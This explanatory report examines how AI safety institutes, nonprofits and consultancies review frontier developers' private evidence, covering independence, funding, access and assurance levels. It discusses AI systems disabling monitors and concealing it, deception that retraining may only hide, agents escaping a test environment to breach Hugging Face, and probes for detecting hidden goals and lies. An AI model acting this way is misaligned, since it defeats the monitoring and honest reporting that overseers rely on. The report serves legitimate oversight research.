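# Government AI safety institutes and outside auditors as stand-ins for public scrutiny

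## Private evidence about AI risk and the bodies that review it for the public

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Outsiders can use the finished products and read what a company chooses to publish, but they cannot see its private evidence, meaning its unpublished test results, internal models, records and what its staff know. In the past few years, governments, nonprofits and commercial firms have built up bodies that see some of this evidence and tell others what they found. This report calls these bodies reviewers.

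Relying on outsiders to review private evidence is an old practice. Shareholders rely on an accounting firm to examine a company's books and sign a statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies also open sensitive material to potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. The practice is still new in AI. Developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they have a large say in the timing, scope and publication of any findings.

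### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

The most obvious gap concerns models that the public cannot use. Developers work with new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to keep certain dangerous systems for internal use, or to give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails. An outsider could not learn much about either by testing the public product, however thoroughly.

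Companies also hold training records, which show what shaped a model's behavior, what went wrong and how the company responded. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) gets around a restriction inside the company, the company has the logs and may be the only party that knows it happened. Internal test results reach the public mostly through system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Brundage and colleagues observe that readers of such public material can rarely work out the precise conditions of a test, whether its result would hold in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news.

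These gaps matter a good deal to anyone judging how hard it is to make AI systems safe. Suppose a model started deceiving its supervisors during training and the developer trained the behavior away. If the first attempt worked, and the deception didn't return under new kinds of tests, that is mildly encouraging. If it took nine attempts, and the last may only have taught the model to hide the deception better, that is somewhat discouraging. The public sees only the version that passed, which could look the same in both cases.

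ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and shares the data with the public. Anyone who doubts the result can, in principle, buy the same car and repeat the test, but outsiders cannot buy an AI model that its developer has not released. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results.

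### Why developers do not publish everything

Developers have two standard reasons for withholding evidence. The first is to protect trade secrets, since competitors want the details of how a company trained a model. Safety researchers often need those same details to understand the model. The second is to prevent misuse, since a full account of where a safeguard fails would also show people how to defeat it. For this reason, companies already withhold details of how they think someone might use their models to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

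Both reasons have merit. Brundage and colleagues accept them, though they also hold that companies could and should publish more than they do. They add that much of the material needs expert interpretation, so publishing it would not by itself leave most readers better informed. But a company with an embarrassing result can cite the same two reasons, and an outsider cannot tell whether they really apply without seeing the material. There is therefore a role for a reviewer that is neither the company nor the general public. The UK government suggested a similar role in 2023, when it said its new institute could act as a "trusted intermediary".

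### The kinds of reviewer

Government institutes are the most prominent reviewers. The UK announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ministers wanted the name to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute is part of the science department and tests leading models before release.

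The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By 12 October, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). It is the same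 body, and its earlier assessments carry the name CAISI. It runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers.

These institutes do not describe their purpose as informing the public. The AI Security Institute says its purpose is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks for the American center, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", but not telling the public about risk. Both institutes have published findings about particular models, but they may do so in pursuit of another goal, and a government can decide that the other goal comes first.

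The leading example among the nonprofits is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US organization that evaluates frontier models and their developers. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a more ambitious plan to assess, company by company, the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and to combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, tests how much models could help someone do dangerous work in biology.

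Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its overseers or pursues aims it hides from them.

Large consultancies are the newest kind of reviewer. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments adopt AI, would supply it with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

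### Evaluation, audit and incident investigation

Reviewers do different kinds of work, and news coverage tends to run them together as "safety testing".

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might have a model try to break into a simulated company network, or put it in a situation where lying would help it finish a task, and record what happens. The UK government stressed when it founded its institute that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and that the institute would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for studies of organizations.

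An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. If a company has promised to restrict access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), an auditor finds out who actually has access by looking at records and interviewing staff, since testing the model would not show this.

An incident investigation starts from an event and works backward. For example, if an agent has reached a system it was supposed to stay out of, the investigator wants to know how it got there, what it did, and whether anyone noticed in time. This depends on logs from the time of the incident. If the developer did not keep them, it cannot provide them later, even if it is willing to cooperate.

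A good result in one of these does not imply a good result in the others. A model can do well in every evaluation while its developer ignores its own security rules. A developer can also pass an audit easily because the standard was weak, which is a concern in a field that is still writing its standards.

### Four conditions for standing in for the public

When a reviewer reports on private evidence, readers rely on it to do something they would otherwise want to do themselves. For that to work, four things have to be true:

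1. The reviewer sees the evidence that bears on the question.
2. It is able to judge that evidence.
3. It is free to report what it concludes.
4. Readers have good reason to believe it.

A hypothetical case shows why all four have to hold at once. A developer is about to release a model that writes software. In internal use, the model has several times switched off the program that monitors it and finished its task without disclosing the shutdown. The developer retrains the model, the behavior stops, and a reviewer comes in to report on whether customers can safely let the model work unsupervised.

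The public could end up reading much the same reassuring report in three different cases. In the first, the developer gives the reviewer only the retrained model, and the reviewer tests it, finds no problem and truthfully says so. In the second, the reviewer also gets the old logs but employs nobody who can tell sabotage from a software fault, so it reports the episodes as technical errors. In the third, a more capable reviewer recognizes the sabotage and asks whether the retraining removed the tendency or only taught the model not to show it during tests, but that passage may never appear because the contract lets the developer remove non-public information.

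Failure at the last step looks different. This time the reviewer sees everything, understands it, publishes freely and concludes, correctly, that the retraining worked. But the developer picked the reviewer, pays it and could replace it next year, and the report contains nothing that a reader could check. A true reassurance of this kind is indistinguishable from a bought one, and a sensible reader will go on believing whatever they believed before. (Bad news from the same reviewer would count for more, since the reviewer had something to lose by giving it.)

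Reviewers can meet the conditions, at least on a narrow question. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a Risk Report, its periodic account of the risks of its models. In one section, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) examined that section using non-public material from the company and published a conclusion that went against the company's interest. The original version of its review, dated 8 May, included the sentence "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." However, METR does have ties to the companies, which provide it with access to models and with tokens, the units in which developers meter model use.

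Cases where a condition fails are just as easy to find. Funding is a rough guide to a body's ability to judge. AI Security Institute figures show more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. Its American counterpart gets $10 million, about an eighth as much, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, ABC News reported. The American center had also stopped publishing its research, which fails the third condition whatever the reason. Britain has also failed this condition. In February 2025, the then technology secretary said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that he had instructed the institute to test models from any country, and that "we can't discuss these results publicly", though allies would receive them. A government may act well on findings it keeps private, but the public has to take that on trust,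 as it already did with the developers.

The first and fourth conditions also tend to conflict. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own statements typically rest on deep access but come from an interested party, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often see too little. Even the deepest outside reviews so far rely on what the company tells the reviewer. On the four-step scale of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, the best current practice reaches only the lowest step. The highest step, at which a reviewer could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

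Embedded evaluation is meant to combine an employee's access and an outsider's credibility in one person. Its success will depend on terms that nobody has yet set. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

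## Choosing and paying the reviewer

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) filled a little of that gap by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's choice of two evaluators is in tension with the rule against dependence. It pays Accenture for its work, and METR takes no money from developers but uses large amounts of free model access from them. Both therefore have something to lose, though this does not mean that either will slant a finding.

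### How a reviewer comes to depend on a developer

The developer usually chooses who reviews it. This gives it influence even when every candidate is honest, because it can pick a reviewer whose methods tend to find the fewest problems or who has little expertise on the awkward question. Outsiders can look at who set the scope of the review and whether the developer goes back to reviewers who have criticized it. Anthropic went back to METR, giving a METR team employee-like access about five months after METR published its finding against the February Risk Report.

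If the developer also pays the reviewer, the reviewer can lose income by giving offense. This might lead a tester to stop looking a day earlier or describe a borderline result in milder words, which is more likely than an outright lie. An outsider would want to know what share of the reviewer's income comes from the developer and what other business the two do together.

Computing credits from an AI company can be an easily overlooked form of payment, depending on what the reviewer uses them for. If the reviewer uses them to test the company's model, they are part of access, just as an accountant sees a client's books without paying. Credits for the reviewer's other research are a subsidy, and a group that gets a lot of them may come to build its work around them. Reviewers could show the difference by publishing how much each company gives and for what purpose.

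A company's strongest lever over a reviewer is probably the power to end access, because a reviewer without access has nothing to report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is unusually frank about the effects. METR wrote that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It let companies drop out silently before they had approved the use of their information. It set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

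METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. Still, a reviewer with a legal right to do the review would have had less reason to think about the company's goodwill. Outsiders cannot notice when a review is quietly dropped, so the sign to look for is an advance announcement of which companies are taking part and for how long.

Some reviewers have also worked for the developers they review, or have friends there. An evaluator who hopes to work at the company next year, or who lives with someone who works there now, may interpret an ambiguous log in the company's favor without being told to. Good disclosures give the dates of past jobs, include job offers still under discussion, and state who stepped aside from which decisions.

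### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have measured how much the terms of an audit can matter by studying factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollution and reports to both the plant and the state regulator.

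Under the system's rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. They randomly selected half of the plants in each region for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

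1. Each plant had to use an auditor picked for it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency back-checked a random 20% of the readings. It turned up unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

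Toward the end of the second year, the agencies also back-checked a random sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention from the regulator than much lower ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and its auditors reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher.

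Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Their character was presumably the same at every plant, so the difference in their reporting came from the terms they worked under. This is perhaps the most useful result for thinking about AI, where people often defend a reviewer by pointing to the integrity of its staff.

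The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the result, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The 80% figure doesn't support copying only the central pool, without the back-checks.

### From factories to AI models

An AI developer that picks and pays its reviewer creates the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat plant did under the old system, and the record there suggests that formal rules on certification and rotation do not fix it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and there are at least three reasons to take that warning seriously for AI.

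Back-checks work when two people can measure the same thing and should get the same number. Some AI evaluations meet this condition. If the developer keeps a saved copy of the model and gives a second team access, that team can repeat a test of hacking ability and compare scores. But readers mostly want to know how likely the model is to do serious harm. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Nobody can pay a reviewer for accuracy on a question without an agreed way to find the right answer.

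Random assignment also requires enough roughly interchangeable auditors. Gujarat required a team of four with the relevant science and engineering degrees, two with at least a year's experience. Far fewer people can judge a frontier developer's private evidence, and with only a handful of developers to review, assigning reviewers at random would make little difference.

Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and Duflo and colleagues think plants cleaned up because they expected more reliable reports to reach a regulator with those powers. A nonprofit that reviews a developer by invitation has no comparable powers. A more truthful report would still be worth having, but it might not lead the developer to improve its conduct.

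### Who pays the private reviewers

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a TED funding initiative), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, so one reviewer partly funds another. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should let it survive the loss of any one company's goodwill. However, it uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so at least some of them are a subsidy in the sense described above.

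AVERI, the nonprofit where Brundage works, has a similar policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. He raised the idea of pooled industry funding to pay for auditing on a larger scale. This resembles the second part of the Gujarat system, and drug companies' fees to the US drug regulator work on a somewhat similar principle.

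By contrast, Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic itself said the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that neither existed yet.

Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients and could survive losing this one, which counts in its favor. The pressure may be greater on Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work. Accenture also expects to invest heavily in this kind of evaluation itself, and will presumably want to sell the service to other developers, who will notice how it treated the first one.

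SecureBio, which also evaluates models for Anthropic, is a nonprofit, so no shareholder profits from a lenient report. But nonprofits can charge fees, and readers of its biology tests should want to know who paid for them. They should also want to know who paid for Apollo Research's tests for deception, which require a lot of judgment. If a reviewer has not said whether the developer paid for a piece of work, readers should treat the question as open and give a reassuring result somewhat less weight.

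### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give ongoing access to embedded evaluators "such as METR". He cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered flatly that it is not.

SE Gyges ranks personal ties as the most serious objection. METR had disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and SE Gyges thinks METR probably would too under the same rules.

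METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it leaves the ties in place. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts. That seems reasonable even for people who think the rest of Gyges's attack goes too far.

SE Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company that employs thousands. At METR's present size the criticism is mostly right, although auditors can sample and so don't need as many people as their clients, and METR now has money to grow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team inside Anthropic at six. A team that size can investigate some chosen questions well, but this is a much smaller job than bank supervision.

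SE Gyges argues that refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars is not independence, because tokens are worth cash. Gyges also points to METR's links to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organization from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

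SE Gyges suspects that the donor intended the RAND money for METR all along, but admits having no proof. METR's ban on gifts from frontier lab employees doesn't cover investors. Still, for the money to influence a finding, a donor would have to care more about the value of a stake in Anthropic than about the cause it is funding, and then pressure METR through an intermediary. That is possible, but it seems a weaker influence than Anthropic's ability to ask METR to leave.

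SE Gyges raises that last point too, but considers it the least important. METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and its staff know it. METR largely concedes this in its own account of its pilot. The strongest reply is that Anthropic has announced the arrangement publicly, so ending it would at least be noticeable.

METR's published work also shows that it is willing to criticize Anthropic. In its May review, METR objected to the sample size and wording of a staff survey on which Anthropic had relied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These reviews do not show what METR would do if it thought Anthropic should stop training a model, which would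 hurt the company far more than published criticism. SE Gyges is right that METR is a poor substitute for a bank supervisor, but underrates how much a critical outsider can add without being one.

### The charge of effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. Its donors funded much of the AI safety field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for being close to both the movement and the companies they would police. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

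Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a structural conflict of interest in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil industry. The essay also cites METR's own conflict policy, under which staff are supposed to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suspects that many outsiders would.

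This charge combines two biases with opposite effects. Financial and social ties to a developer should make a reviewer too lenient, whereas a shared belief that AI may destroy humanity should make it too alarmed. These biases need not cancel out, because a reviewer could overrate the danger from AI in general and still underrate the danger from the company where its friends work. But a critic ought to say which error to expect, because a reassuring report deserves more weight if the reviewer is an alarmist and less if it is a friend of the developer.

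METR's spokesperson replied that the organization takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined its board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. That may well be true, and it explains why the ties exist, but it does not make them harmless. Bak-Coleman's argument requires only that the public has reason to doubt, not that anyone acted badly.

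Cotra instead suggests that evaluators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. This would help against both kinds of bias. But evaluators can publish only what the developer allows them to, and readers still have to trust that evaluators are not lying about what they saw.

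Reviewers from outside this social circle have other conflicts of interest. Consultancies want to sell services to the companies they review. Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer, suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would make competitors the reviewers.

### Independence rules and the shortage of people

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for most of these problems. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a favorable auditor, and people moving between industry and auditing would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The proposals are less definite about payment, calling for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI helped write the paper. They would have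 to follow these rules but might also get a good deal of work from them.

They also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, like the body that oversees the accountants of listed companies in the United States. Duflo and colleagues give a reason not to expect too much from that model. When Congress created that body in 2002, three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favor of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

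Evaluators have meanwhile written their own standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and is published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. Bak-Coleman (2026) describes its gaps in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not staff who recently left one or are discussing a job with one. During METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market debut, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in the same report. In another case, a METR staff member who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that covered OpenAI.

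AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, readers could suspect bias in a harsh report on OpenAI, just as they could in a soft report on Anthropic.

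Some of these gaps would be easy to close. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and evaluators could adopt a similar rule without losing any reviewers, because it only requires disclosure. Rules that exclude people are harder to adopt, because few people outside the frontier developers have worked on training a frontier model, and current and former staff hold much of the knowledge a reviewer needs. A cooling-off period of several years would keep out the former OpenAI employee until most of what that person knew about OpenAI was out of date. A ban on close social ties might remove a large part of the field. Every exclusion also makes it harder to increase the number of auditors quickly without losing quality, as Brundage and colleagues want to do.

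They suggest that organizations subcontract or form consortia when one of them lacks the expertise. American heart specialists have a compromise that might also suit AI. According to Bak-Coleman, an expert with ties to a relevant company, including the maker of a competing product, may join the discussion of a treatment guideline but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. A former employee of a developer could similarly help colleagues understand its training records and leave the conclusions to them. This requires enough colleagues without such ties who can understand and challenge the explanation, which is hard to arrange in a team of six.

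## Getting enough access to judge a developer's claims

A former employee can explain a developer's training records to a team of reviewers only if the developer lets the team see them. Most outside reviewers see far less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, noted that these reviewers typically query a model through an API (an interface for software) and cannot look inside it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that reviewers often get limited information and little time. How much these limits matter depends on what the developer is claiming.

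### Kinds of access, from the product to the staff

An auditor needs only the public product to test a claim that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, because one trick question that gets an explanation refutes it. But the auditor can't tell from the product whether the underlying model could give the instructions, because a separate filter may be blocking the answer.

To judge a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a reviewer needs a version with the safeguards removed. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing such versions to put an upper bound on the risk if the safeguards fail. If experts get no useful help from this version, that supports the claim. The test doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, so a reviewer will often want the version with safeguards too.

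Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the public may see only a summary. The full text helps test a claim about why a model did something. If an agent deleted a file it should have kept, its reasoning may show that it misread the instructions, or that it knew the rule and broke it anyway. But the text cannot prove that the model had no hidden aim, because a model can leave out its real reasons.

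With deeper access, auditors can also examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. These can help them test a claim that the model has no hidden goal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. But the weights do not show which tools and permissions the company gives the model, so auditors cannot confirm from the weights that the company has it under control.

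A reviewer with access to unreleased models can test a developer's claim that its best internal model is no more dangerous than the best one it sells, but cannot tell whether the developer has disclosed every model. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking what the developer's computing hardware was used for, since a large secret training run would leave some of that use unaccounted for. They consider this technically hard, and expect less thorough audits to rely on the developer's own statement that it has disclosed everything.

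Institutes and auditors can use training and incident records to check claims about the past, such as that the developer never rewarded a model for deceiving its supervisors, or that staff noticed an escaped agent within an hour. But these records cannot rule out incidents that the developer's monitoring missed.

Staff interviews are probably the best way to find out whether people follow the written rules. A release checklist may be complete only because someone ticked every box the night before. But interviews cannot establish how a model will behave, and people are less likely to be frank if their manager is in the room.

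No single kind of access covers everything a developer needs to show. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make about models that might try to subvert them. Each depends on different evidence:

- Training did not reward subversion (training records).
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it (a model to test, preferably with its internals).
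- The model never attempted it while working inside the company (internal logs).
- Its reasoning would give it away (the full written reasoning, and some way to check that it is honest).

### Time, computing power and staff

Even a reviewer with deep access may have too little time to use it. After OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigation covered only seven questions, agreed in advance, and that the researchers could not query the main model involved. Six days might be enough to answer seven narrow questions, but it leaves little time to investigate unexpected findings.

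Newer arrangements at OpenAI allow more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months. Transluce, another research group, will have six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The rarer a problem is, the more computing power a reviewer needs to detect it. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 100. A reviewer who can do only 50 test runs has about a 61% chance of seeing no sabotage (0.99^50). With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. A single run of an agent can take hours, so a reviewer with a small computing budget or a strict cap on queries can miss a real problem, even with no limits on what they may ask the model.

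### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and scope in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
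| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; incident records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
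| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models; training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Completely new ways to evade detection |

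The biggest practical change is from AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, to AAL-2, where it relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that it "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An AAL-2 auditor could report that it had repeated the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure.

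Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, class METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. That rating is modest for one of the more serious outside reviews of its time. A reader could take the review as a check for glaring errors, but not as evidence that Anthropic had hidden nothing.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It predicted that AAL-2 would become achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but the team will work under "scoped rules of access", and the level it reaches will depend on what those rules let it see.

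### How much extra access helps

Developers resist deep access, so it would be useful to know when a reviewer can do without it. Goyal and colleagues tested whether more data or computing power can make up for less access. They used a probe, a small neural network that learns an audit task from labeled examples, in place of a human auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it got, and how large the probe was. They use "compute" to mean the probe's size, not the computing power needed to run the audited model.

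For each combination of data and access, they trained the probe 64 times and recorded the best score. They then drew lines connecting combinations with the same score. If one line passes through both "much data, little access" and "little data, much access", an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other. If extra access never improves the score, the developer can withhold it without making the auditor's results worse.

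How much extra access helped depended on the task. One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each. Extra access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see from outside.

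Another task was to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's final prediction did no better than chance, however much data it had. It did better when given more of the model's internals. Both experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with publicly available weights. The probe's score, known as AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With 3,000 example conversations and no access to the model's hidden layers (its internal stages of computation), the probe scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 examples and access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite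 make up for the missing layer. With both the layer and the 3,000 examples, it scored 0.98, getting about two pairs in 100 wrong, compared with ten when it had the same examples but no layer.

Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. A developer might therefore be able to give a reviewer most of what this task requires by sharing activations from that one layer instead of the weights. But one of the four models didn't fit the pattern, so a rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

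The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data or access sometimes made them worse, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. The training examples came from models instructed to deceive. A reviewer looking for deception that nobody asked for will not have a neat set of labeled examples, so the 0.98 probably overstates how well probes would do in a real review. Better detection methods could, however, achieve more with the same access.

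### Why a finding may not hold inside the company

Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treat it as typical. Auditors can correctly conclude that the flagship system is well controlled but miss a more dangerous one, such as an internal tool with broader permissions than the public product.

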